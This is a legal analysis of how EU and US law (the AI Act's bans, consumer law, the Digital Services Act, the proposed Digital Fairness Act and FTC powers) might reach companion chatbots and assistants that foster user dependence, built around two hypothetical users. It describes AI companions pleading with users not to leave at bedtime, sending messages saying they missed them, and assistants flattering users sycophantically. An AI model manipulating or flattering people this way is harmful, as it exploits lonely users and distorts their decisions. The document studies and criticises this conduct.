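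Causation is likely to be the main point of dispute. Paragraph 94 focuses on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it, while paragraph 96 excludes harm from outside causes that it could neither foresee nor control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in his personal life that the provider does not know about. This defence is weaker for a companion app than for most products, because an app that invites users to confide in it every night and keeps a record may hold detailed information about their personal lives.

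### Why loneliness is not on the list

Article 5(1)(b) is easier to satisfy in some respects. It requires the exploitation of a vulnerability rather than a manipulative or deceptive technique, and a regulator need not show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. But it still requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, and it protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission treats this list as exhaustive (paragraph 103).

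Children have the most to gain from the ban. The Commission says they are particularly prone to forming attachments to AI (paragraph 105), and gives the example of a system that simulates human emotion with children, fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they spend with it (paragraph 116). It also calls for a precautionary approach, because a risk that is acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for a child. The ban also covers older people with reduced cognitive capacities and people with disabilities, including long-term mental impairments.

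Loneliness alone is not a vulnerability covered by the ban. In paragraph 109 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that a "specific" situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. It excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. "Grievances" is not the usual word for mourning, but the same reasoning would exclude grief, since anyone can be bereaved. A widower of 80 might therefore still qualify because of his age, but bereavement alone would not qualify a widower of 50.

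The reasoning is not entirely convincing, because the same paragraph accepts that temporary unemployment may count, and anyone can lose a job too. A better defence of the exclusion is that a list including common emotional states would cover almost everyone. The Commission notes that exploiting people's loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator would then have to prove both the manipulative technique and the impaired decision.

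### The two test cases

| Element | Companion case | Assistant case |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met by the pleas | Doubtful |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Arguable | Weak |
| Significant harm | Doubtful on these facts | Very doubtful |
| Plausible link to the harm | Arguable | Weak |
| Listed vulnerability, for 5(1)(b) only | Not met | Not met |

In the companion case, the pleas are the best evidence of a manipulative technique because they appear just after the man types that he is going to bed and appeal to his politeness or guilt. It does not matter much that he knows he is talking to software. The stored memories and monthly subscription are ordinary product features, though the memories could make the pleas more effective.

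Distortion is harder to establish. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the plea delayed people by less than half a minute on average, and a court might not consider that substantial. The man often stays longer than he meant to, which supports the regulator's case, and his two failed attempts to cancel are more serious than any single late night. But he may have closed the cancellation page because he likes the app. The regulator would want evidence that the pleas, or the fear of hurting the companion, changed his mind.

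The case probably fails on the requirement of significant harm. The man has no diagnosis and has lost little money. Social isolation can contribute to significant harm, and the Commission lists it in paragraph 119 among the possible effects of a chatbot that targets disadvantaged people, but his friendships might have lapsed anyway. A regulator would only need to show that the pleas are reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm, but the trials described earlier do not show this.

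Article 5(1)(a) would fit far better if he had stopped sleeping, or if he had told the app he was suicidal and it had again pleaded with him to stay. If he were 15, the regulator could also use Article 5(1)(b). But he is in his fifties and has no disability, so he falls outside that provision, and living alone does not change this. Even if he lost his job, the regulator would need to link his susceptibility to his unemployment, because paragraph 102 requires the vulnerability to result from membership of the listed group.

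The assistant case is weak on the first contested element. The woman became dependent mostly because the assistant gave her good drafts and sensible answers, and competent help is not a manipulative technique. The assistant's confident mistakes don't strengthen the case either. Under paragraph 73, a chatbot that incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health.

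Her better argument is about the assistant's agreeableness. A model can learn to flatter because the people rating its answers reward flattery, which resembles the process in paragraph 69. Cheng and colleagues showed that a model's agreement changes how people view their own conduct. If the assistant had praised her plan to leave a secure job and she had lost a year's income, that could be significant economic harm. She would still have to show that the flattery, rather than her own wishes, led her to resign.

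Her loss of skill is a much weaker basis. It is not physical or financial harm, and it counts as psychological harm only on a generous reading. The European Commission does mention reduced cognitive capacities in paragraph 105 and impaired learning in paragraph 116, but in both places the victims are children. (Articles 4 and 14, on AI literacy and automation bias, do not help her either, since they concern companies' staff and high-risk systems.)

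### Is the harm threshold too high?

BEUC criticises the harm threshold, and Claire Boine, a legal scholar who has written about AI companions, argues that the Act leaves a gap on manipulation. The European Commission's own explanation of the Act supports much of this criticism. In paragraph 134, the Commission accepts that manipulative systems fall outside both bans, in principle, if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In paragraph 136, it acknowledges that consumer law has no such threshold. The Act therefore permits some conduct that everyone involved would call manipulation. To stop that conduct, a regulator must first prove that it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which is the most disputed fact about dependence.

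The best reply is that the threshold is lower than it looks. The guidelines include psychological harm, take account of cumulative harm, and allow authorities to act before anyone is harmed. The bans also widened during negotiations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour even if no one intended it, and it counts financial harm. There is also a reasonable case for some threshold, because a breach can lead to the Act's highest fines and the product's removal from the market. Milder manipulation might be better handled under another law with less severe consequences.

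This reply refutes the claim that the Act ignores slow emotional harm, though it relies heavily on guidelines that a court could reject. The ban still does not cover manipulation whose harm is modest or unproven, and most of the current evidence on companion apps is about manipulation of that kind.

Legislators amended Article 5 in 2026 but did not lower the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans and left points (a) and (b) unchanged. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, one on AI that produces realistic intimate images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and the other on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The February 2025 guidelines do not cover these bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out, but they remain the Commission's guidance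 on the older ones.

Neither new ban contains a test of significant harm. A provider can breach them even if its system is not meant to produce such material, provided the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could use the same formula for pleas at bedtime, since an auditor can reproduce those as well. That would be harder to justify, because the harm of such pleas is more open to dispute, while hardly anyone disputes that sexual images made without consent are harmful.

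### The duty to disclose

Companion chatbots that Article 5 does not ban must still comply with Article 50(1). It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it covers both free and paid products, and providers outside the EU that sell into the EU. Providers must inform users clearly, no later than their first interaction. The guidelines' examples include AI companions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

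The Digital Omnibus did not delay this duty. A separate rule, Article 50(2), requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and the Omnibus gave providers of systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply with it.

Disclosure does little for either test case, because the man knows his companion is software and the woman never thought her assistant was a person. An Article 50 notice also does not protect a company that breaches Article 5. The Commission considers that a chatbot's deceptive techniques may still distort people's behaviour despite a notice, and the ban can then apply if its other conditions are met.

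Some AI companions face heavier duties because they are built to detect how the user feels. The Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the requirements for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, so an app that infers sadness from typed messages is not covered.

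### Who enforces the bans

Which authority enforces the ban depends on who built the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A national market surveillance authority normally supervises a small companion app that uses another company's model. The AI Office would therefore handle the assistant case, while an authority in the man's own country might handle the companion case.

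Anyone who believes a company has breached the Act can complain. A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to look into it, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The amended Act also lets the AI Office obtain internal records that outside researchers lack. It can order a company to explain its system and preserve documents, and its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office has five years to act, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends, which helps when harm takes years to emerge.

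A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99 applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized businesses, so a companion app with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding a breach, and impose daily penalties on one that disobeys. The fines it collects go to the EU budget, and a user who wants compensation has to rely on other liability laws.

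The bans are largely untested. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* recorded no formal action over any prohibited practice as of April 2026, and said national authorities' powers to check products would not begin until August. Regulators have moved faster on sexualised images. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators have opened formal investigations connected with images such as those generated by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Those investigations concern output that a regulator can see in a single image, rather than the effects of months of conversation on a user.

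## Do European rules on dark patterns and addictive design cover chatbots?

European consumer law already covers most chatbots and, unlike the AI Act's bans, does not require significant harm. It is poorly suited to dependence because legislators wrote it mainly with the moment of sale in mind, and dependence develops during use. The European Commission proposed a replacement, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including some simulated relationships with AI, but it would do very little for someone who is losing the ability to write.

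### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal that would replace the 2005 directive, describes the directive as a general safety net that covers a trader's conduct before, during and after a transaction, even if the trader is based outside the EU.

An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless he buys. The drafters were probably thinking of doorstep salesmen, but an AI companion that pleads that it exists solely for its user makes a similar appeal. The entry does not cover that plea as written, because the entry concerns a purchase and a trader's livelihood. It does show that legislators were willing to ban an appeal to guilt whether or not it worked.

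For practices outside the annex, a regulator has to consider the effect on consumers' decisions. A practice is misleading if it gives false information about matters such as a product's nature or main characteristics, presents true information deceptively, or leaves out something material. An advertisement for a companion that "truly cares" makes a claim about the product's nature that would be hard for any company to substantiate. But the directive allows exaggeration that nobody takes literally, and a company would argue that customers understand the claim as sales talk.

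The rules on aggressive practices are a better fit for chatbots that plead with users at bedtime. They apply when harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. A company arguably has such a position over a lonely man if its app has stored a year of his confidences. Authorities look at the timing and persistence of the pressure, obstacles to ending a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

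The general clause covers other conduct that falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader acting honestly and in good faith. Companies whose apps use manipulative farewells could not defend themselves just by saying that all their competitors do the same, because the standard refers to honest market practice. Flourish also offers a companion without such messages.

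All of these tests require an actual or likely effect on a transactional decision. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that even the decision to enter a shop can qualify. The Commission's 2021 guidance applied similar reasoning to the decision to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. That interpretation would cover someone who stays in a conversation with a chatbot after meaning to end it, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

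A harder question is whether a chatbot's reply is a "commercial practice" at all. The directive defines the term as conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. An advertisement qualifies, but a reply long after the user signed up may simply be the product. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, wanted legislators to widen the definition to all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in its guide *Digital Regulation* that existing EU law reaches addictive design only "to a very limited extent".

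That seems too pessimistic for companion apps. A chatbot's plea for the user to stay only makes the conversation longer and helps the company keep a customer, so it looks much more like a sales method than part of the service. A sympathetic reply to news of a bad day is different, because the customer is paying for that kind of reply.

The directive has one practical advantage over the AI Act. Since 2022, it has required national law to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The man in the companion case, for example, could ask for a partial refund of his subscription.

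### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. That description fits a chatbot's plea to keep talking at bedtime quite well, but the article applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information at their users' request and disseminate it to the public. A social network does this, but a chatbot in a private conversation does not, because it sends its reply to only one person.

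Character.AI is more plausibly a platform, at least where people publish characters for others to use. Even among platforms, the Act exempts small companies from Article 25, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million. The article also does not apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data-protection law covers. Since the directive covers most of what businesses do to consumers, Article 25 adds little in a typical consumer case.

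Other parts of the DSA can apply to a chatbot that is part of a larger service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into how X had deployed Grok. It relied on X's duties as a "very large online platform", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Snapchat is in the same category, so its duties extend to its chatbot, My AI.

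A general assistant can also come under the Act through its search function. The threshold for a very large search engine is also 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported that about 120 million people a month there used ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Very large search engines must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' mental well-being, but Article 25 does not apply to them. It is also unclear how far their duties would extend to conversations that involve no search, such as the requests for emails and advice that make up most of the woman's use in the assistant case.

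### The TikTok case

The nearest precedent on addictive design concerns TikTok, a video app. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' well-being and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested changes to the basic design, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective breaks at night.

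TikTok rejected these findings, which are not a final decision. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report published two days before the Commission's proposal, still described both TikTok and Meta as under investigation.

The case rests on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, rather than on Article 25. The Commission can therefore ask whether the company looked for signs of harm and responded adequately, without having to find an injured user and prove what caused the injury. This suits a harm that takes years to appear. The same approach would work for chatbots. A company could easily count how often people keep typing after saying goodnight, and a regulator could ask what the company did about it. But the duty does not apply to a companion app with only a million users, however manipulative its design. Findings about endless video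 feeds also would not establish that a warm conversational manner has similar effects.

### Italy's fine on Replika

Data-protection law has already led to a penalty against a companion app. In February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data because it was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing the data, had given users inadequate privacy information, and had no working age check, although it said it excluded minors.

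Concern about vulnerable users prompted the case, but emotional dependence was not among the three breaches. A company with a proper legal basis, a clear privacy notice and a reliable age check could avoid all three and still offer a companion chatbot that pleads with adults every night.

Privacy law worked here because the breaches were easy to prove. The Garante could read the privacy notice and test the registration page, and it did not have to show that Replika had made anyone lonelier. An order to stop processing data is also a strong remedy against a product that cannot run without data. The fine may have affected the product's design. Replika's age check was the strictest of the three that the SciencesPo clinic and BEUC later tested, though Luka may have had other reasons for improving it.

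### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, carry over its substance and add a chapter on digital practices. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September to protect minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

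| Subject | Law in force | Proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A directive, which 27 countries implement in national law | A regulation, which applies directly |
| Continuing to use a service | A transactional decision, according to non-binding guidance | A transactional decision, under Article 3(3) |
| Grounds of vulnerability | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement |
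| Manipulative interfaces | Specific ban for online platforms only | Ban for every trader with an online interface, plus a blacklist |
| Addictive features | No specific rule | A duty to let users switch them off, under Article 17 |
| Highest fines in cross-border cases | National maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | The same, plus Commission fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

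In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the provisions on continued use and vulnerability, which turn existing interpretations into clear legislation. The provision on continued use would prevent a company from arguing that staying online for another half-hour is not a decision covered by consumer law.

The new vulnerability test goes further than the AI Act, whose list of vulnerabilities the Commission interprets as excluding loneliness. It could cover a recently widowed man of 50, since bereavement is a specific misfortune and can impair judgement. Ordinary loneliness is less likely to qualify, because the test requires circumstances to be grave. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the digital-rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), discusses the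 change under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She argues that exhaustion, money worries, distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to commercial pressure. A company can infer such states from behaviour long before they become grave.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording largely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever the business model. A breach of any rule in the new chapter would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator who found that an app lacked the required off switch would not also have to prove that this had changed anyone's decisions.

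Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the off switch applies to features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. The company therefore need not intend this effect, and the AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't require intention either. Domínguez de Olazábal describes the test as covering "compulsive or excessive" use and lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among the features in Article 17. The KIDS Act has a different test for chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

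The difference between the two tests could decide some cases. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes each evening, and no longer confides in anyone else, may be emotionally dependent on it without using it compulsively or excessively. The rule for children would cover that dependence, but the rule for adults might not.

The Commission could impose the largest fines only for widespread infringements across much of the EU. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes these powers to a separate reform of consumer enforcement. National authorities would deal with a companion app popular in only two or three countries. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

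### Is a chatbot's personality an interface?

The DSA's definition of an interface includes any software, such as a website or an app, and not only the buttons, menus and pop-ups that people usually think of. Article 10 of the proposal borrows its main wording from the DSA, so a court would probably start from that definition, and a chatbot would easily satisfy it.

A court would still have to decide whether the ban covers a chatbot's messages. The best argument that it does is that companies could otherwise avoid the ban by moving the manipulation into the conversation. A conventional app might show a pop-up with the question "Are you sure you want to leave?", and an AI companion's message can include the same question at the same moment and for the same purpose.

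Article 10 covers how a trader operates an interface as well as how it designs one, and its test includes likely effects. It can therefore apply even if a company argues that nobody designed the sentence because the model composed it for one user. The company chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and can test how it responds when users say goodbye. If a third of the people who try to leave receive a plea to stay, that is a property of the product, even if the wording changes every time.

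Article 10 would be harder to apply to an entire personality, because warmth, humour and remembering birthdays affect everything a companion says without pushing the user towards any particular decision. Article 17 is more relevant. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaked draft, describes a right to switch off AI features that simulate a personal relationship to encourage continued interaction. On that wording, a chatbot's personality could be an addictive feature only if it simulates a relationship and thereby encourages people to keep talking. The type of product would matter less, so a general assistant with a flirtatious voice might qualify while a blunt companion might not.

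The link to excessive use could be difficult to prove. A regulator could cite Kirk and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's friendly manner made people more eager for AI companionship in future. But a company could cite their finding that the manner's effect on how engaging people found the conversations shrank over a month.

The Commission has also left open the older question of whether a chatbot's conversation counts as a commercial practice. Its explanatory memorandum states that the new rules on dark patterns and addictive design apply "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning practices by businesses towards consumers. A company could therefore still argue that its companion chatbot's affection is the product rather than a way of selling it. That argument is much weaker because Article 17 expressly refers to AI interactions, and the reference would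 have little purpose if conversation could never be a commercial practice.

### The companion case

Under current law, the man's best claim is that the pleas are an aggressive practice. Their timing and the company's detailed record of his loneliness support it. But the average delay in the farewell experiments was short, so such pleas may not significantly impair freedom of choice. The directive requires only a likely effect on a decision, not an injury, so a regulator could bring this case without showing why his friendships lapsed. A realistic result would be an order to stop the pleas.

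The proposal would make that case easier. Its blacklist of ten practices includes repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. Every night, the man decides to stop talking and the app tries to change his mind. If the entry covers this, the app's pleas would be unlawful whatever their effect on him. The company would argue that the drafters meant nagging about purchases and settings, not about leaving a chat. Article 3(3) weakens this argument because it would make continued use a transactional decision.

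The messages saying that the app missed him are harder to classify. Punto Informatico's list, taken from the leaked draft, includes notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. But the companion did message him, and he knows it is a chatbot. These messages fit Article 17 better, since their obvious purpose is to bring him back.

Stanciuc reports that the proposal would also require companies to send him reminders before his subscription renews and to let him cancel in a few clicks. But he has already found the cancellation page twice, and nothing on it stopped him from cancelling. An easier procedure would not help him much, because the obstacle is his attachment to the companion.

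### The assistant case

The woman has no comparable claim under either law. Her assistant does not pressure her or obstruct her when she wants to leave. The directive covers free services, but she pays nothing for the assistant and so has no subscription fees to recover.

Her best argument under current law depends on what the company has advertised. If it promised honest or objective advice, a regulator could cite the excessive agreement that Cheng and colleagues found in leading models, and argue that the promise was misleading about one of the product's main characteristics. Such a case would address the quality of the advice but not what has happened to her writing.

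She could also argue that the company left out material information by not warning her that long use might weaken her skills. That claim would be strong if the risk were well established, but the experiments described earlier lasted minutes or hours. A company cannot easily be at fault for omitting a warning that researchers could not yet support with confidence.

The off switch would not help her, because her use is not compulsive and she can already close the assistant in a second. Calling her two years of delegation "excessive" would require judging that she ought to write more of her own emails, which she has never said she wants to do. She became dependent on the assistant because it is fast, available and gives mostly good answers, and a switch that turned those features off would leave her with a worse assistant.

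### Would people use an off switch?

Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience, reasoning she finds hard to accept. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tiresome and then used the resulting frustration to argue for weaker privacy law. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for a stronger rule that would presume addictive design unfair when it removes cues to stop or relies on emotional profiling.

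Her argument is especially strong for companion apps. Someone who struggles to say goodnight to a companion is unlikely to open a settings menu and turn off the features that keep him there. But turning everything off by default would also be difficult, because he subscribed for a simulated relationship. A better rule would treat the features separately. Companies could keep the companion's warmth on by default but leave out unprompted messages and pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, unless the user asks for them. Satisfied customers would lose almost nothing.

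Companies might also use the off switch as an excuse for manipulative design. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that some of the features in Article 17 may already be unlawful as manipulation, and she wants the text to say that offering an opt-out is no defence. Article 29 would, however, ban conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. It is hard to see how a companion chatbot could then lawfully plead with users not to turn off the Article 17 features.

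Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's proposed power to update the new digital rules without fresh legislation, but they want it to cover the entire blacklist, including offline practices. They also think the proposal's title is wrong, since the proposal would govern shops and doorstep sellers as well as apps. The power is already broad enough for chatbots. If companies replaced pleading with another way of delaying people, the Commission could add that tactic to the blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes about how far the power may go, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

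### The objections from industry

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, calls addictive design a "made-up category" (ITIF, 2026). It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction, and that a test of compulsive or excessive use could apply to books and television.

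The point about evidence is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", especially for chatbots, where the research is newer. It is a weaker criticism of the rule, because consumer law does not require a diagnosis before it protects people from pressure. The farewell experiments show that a companion can delay people who have said they want to leave, which is a reason to act whether or not anyone is addicted. ITIF has a stronger objection to "excessive", since a company cannot tell from the word alone how many hours of conversation are too many.

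Technology companies mainly argued that the new law was unnecessary. In DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a response to the Commission's early plans, the industry's European trade association said that existing consumer, data-protection and digital laws already covered these practices. It warned that a general duty of "fairness by design" would be vague, and that reversing the burden of proof would lead companies to over-comply. Apple, Google and TikTok argued much the same, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, which says the argument has some "surface appeal". According to 东方财富网, Germany's government also objected, saying that it wanted to amend the existing directive and thought the need for a regulation had not been sufficiently proven.

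The Commission says that general principles have proved hard to enforce. Its 2024 review of consumer law found that the directive remained useful but left gaps and legal uncertainty, and that national interpretations differed. A regulation would also allow the Commission to enforce the rules itself in some cases. The Commission estimates that the package would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, and impose continuing costs of €678 million on business. Counting lost time matters for chatbots because a subscriber pays nothing extra for half an hour of unwanted conversation.

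Industry's argument is stronger on the companion's pleas than on its personality. A determined authority could probably challenge the pleas under the existing directive, although clear rules would make the case cheaper and quicker. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that current law often prohibits deceptive design but says it has spread anyway. The existing directive is much less clear on simulated relationships, and Article 17 would add something new there.

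### Do advertising-funded chatbots gain from dependence?

Advertising makes these questions more pressing because, as Goutbeek argued, it rewards a company for the time users spend and for how much they reveal. Each extra message, including those people send after a manipulative farewell, gives the company another chance to show an advertisement. Longer conversations therefore raise profits whenever the extra advertising revenue exceeds the cost of computing.

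Advertisers also pay to reach people who are about to spend money, however briefly they stay. Search engines have earned money from advertising for decades while sending people away within seconds, because someone who types "hotel in Lisbon" is about to buy something. A general assistant may likewise earn more from one question about hotels than from an hour spent consoling someone. If so, advertising gives its provider a stronger reason to have people consult it on every decision than to keep them talking. That would encourage the habit the woman in the assistant case has developed, and she would hardly notice any pressure.

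Subscriptions do not remove the incentive either. If a reply costs a tenth of a cent to produce and a customer who renews is worth €60 in profit over the next year, the reply covers its cost by raising the chance of renewal by one in 60,000. Replika, which sells subscriptions, was among the apps that used manipulative farewells. A rule that applied only to chatbots with advertisements would therefore miss much of the problem.

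Article 12 of the proposal would deal with part of this. It would ban advertising based on profiles that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life, extending to other traders a restriction that now binds online platforms. People tell companion chatbots a lot of this information. But loneliness itself is not on the list of sensitive data, and an advertisement that responds only to the current conversation may not involve profiling. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. If the man's companion suggested a dating service after he mentioned his empty flat, he would have to rely on the general rules against manipulation and undue influence.

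## What can the FTC and state attorneys general do under existing American law?

The FTC and state attorneys general rely mainly on general bans on unfair and deceptive practices, which they can apply to chatbots without new legislation. American law has no counterpart to the rules on addictive features in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act. The general bans work well against false claims about what a chatbot can do, and they might also stop a companion chatbot from pleading with people who are trying to leave. Users' gradual loss of skill is much harder to challenge under them, although Florida has sued OpenAI partly on that ground.

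### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

To prove deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The FTC judges targeted advertising from the viewpoint of the targeted group, so it could assess an advertisement aimed at lonely people as a lonely person would understand it.

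To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The European Commission interprets the AI Act more strictly, looking for a significant effect on individuals. American courts generally treat an injury as avoidable if people have reason to expect it and a way to prevent it.

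Congress has discouraged the FTC from using its unfairness power too freely. In 1978 the agency proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the Washington Post's editorial board accused the FTC of becoming a "great national nanny", and Congress then curbed its powers. When Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994, it barred the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The FTC therefore cannot ban a product feature merely because it thinks people would be better off less attached to their chatbots.

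The FTC also has limited power to make a company pay under Section 5 alone. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, its usual route, to win refunds in federal court. It can order a company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Larger payments usually come from settlements or from narrower laws with their own penalties, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

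### Therapy claims, pleas and lost skills

The FTC could most easily challenge a false promise of therapy. If the company in the companion case had advertised its app as a therapist that relieves depression, the FTC would need little more than the advertisement and evidence that the company could not support it, because people choose treatments based on such claims. In 2016 Lumos Labs paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had no adequate evidence for claiming that its Lumosity brain-training games could delay cognitive decline. In 2024 DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a similar FTC case over its promise of a "robot lawyer". The FTC did not have to prove that either product had harmed its users.

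The man's app promised only a friend who is always there, and it is always available. Its messages saying it missed him are false if the software has no feelings, but he knows he is talking to software. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI argues that such knowledge does not settle the matter, because someone who knows he is talking to a machine may still believe it is aware. A regulator using this argument would need evidence, perhaps from a survey, that reasonable customers believe the software is aware and that this belief affects what they do.

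The pleas at bedtime fit unfairness better. The delay is trivial for one person, but the FTC can add up small losses across all of an app's users. However, under the FTC's policy, emotional impact is not ordinarily enough to make a practice unfair, and the agency has seldom built a case on lost time alone. The man's subscription fees would be a more conventional, financial injury if the FTC could show that the pleas had kept customers paying after they had decided to cancel.

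The company's best defence is that the man could have avoided the harm. He has seen the pleas every night for a year, so he has reason to expect them, and he can close the app without saying goodbye. The FTC would have to answer that the app had weakened his ability to leave, much as the dance-studio salesmen did when they kept a customer in the room. But nobody has locked the man in, and a judge might well find the comparison strained. The company would do worse on the final element, because the pleas add no obvious benefit to the companion. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* warns that banning persuasion that deceives nobody creates legal uncertainty and discourages companies from experimenting with app design. That would be a serious objection to a ban on warmth, but it is weaker against a ban on pleas to stay awake, which few customers would miss.

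In the assistant case, avoidability is the woman's strongest point, since she could not see the loss coming. The other two elements are much harder to establish. The FTC would have to show that long use is at least likely to cause a substantial loss of skill, and the available experiments mostly tested people minutes after they lost access to the AI. It would also have to weigh that loss against two years of useful drafts and sensible advice. The benefit and the harm come from the same feature, so the FTC could not ask for just the harmful part to be removed, as it could with a plea.

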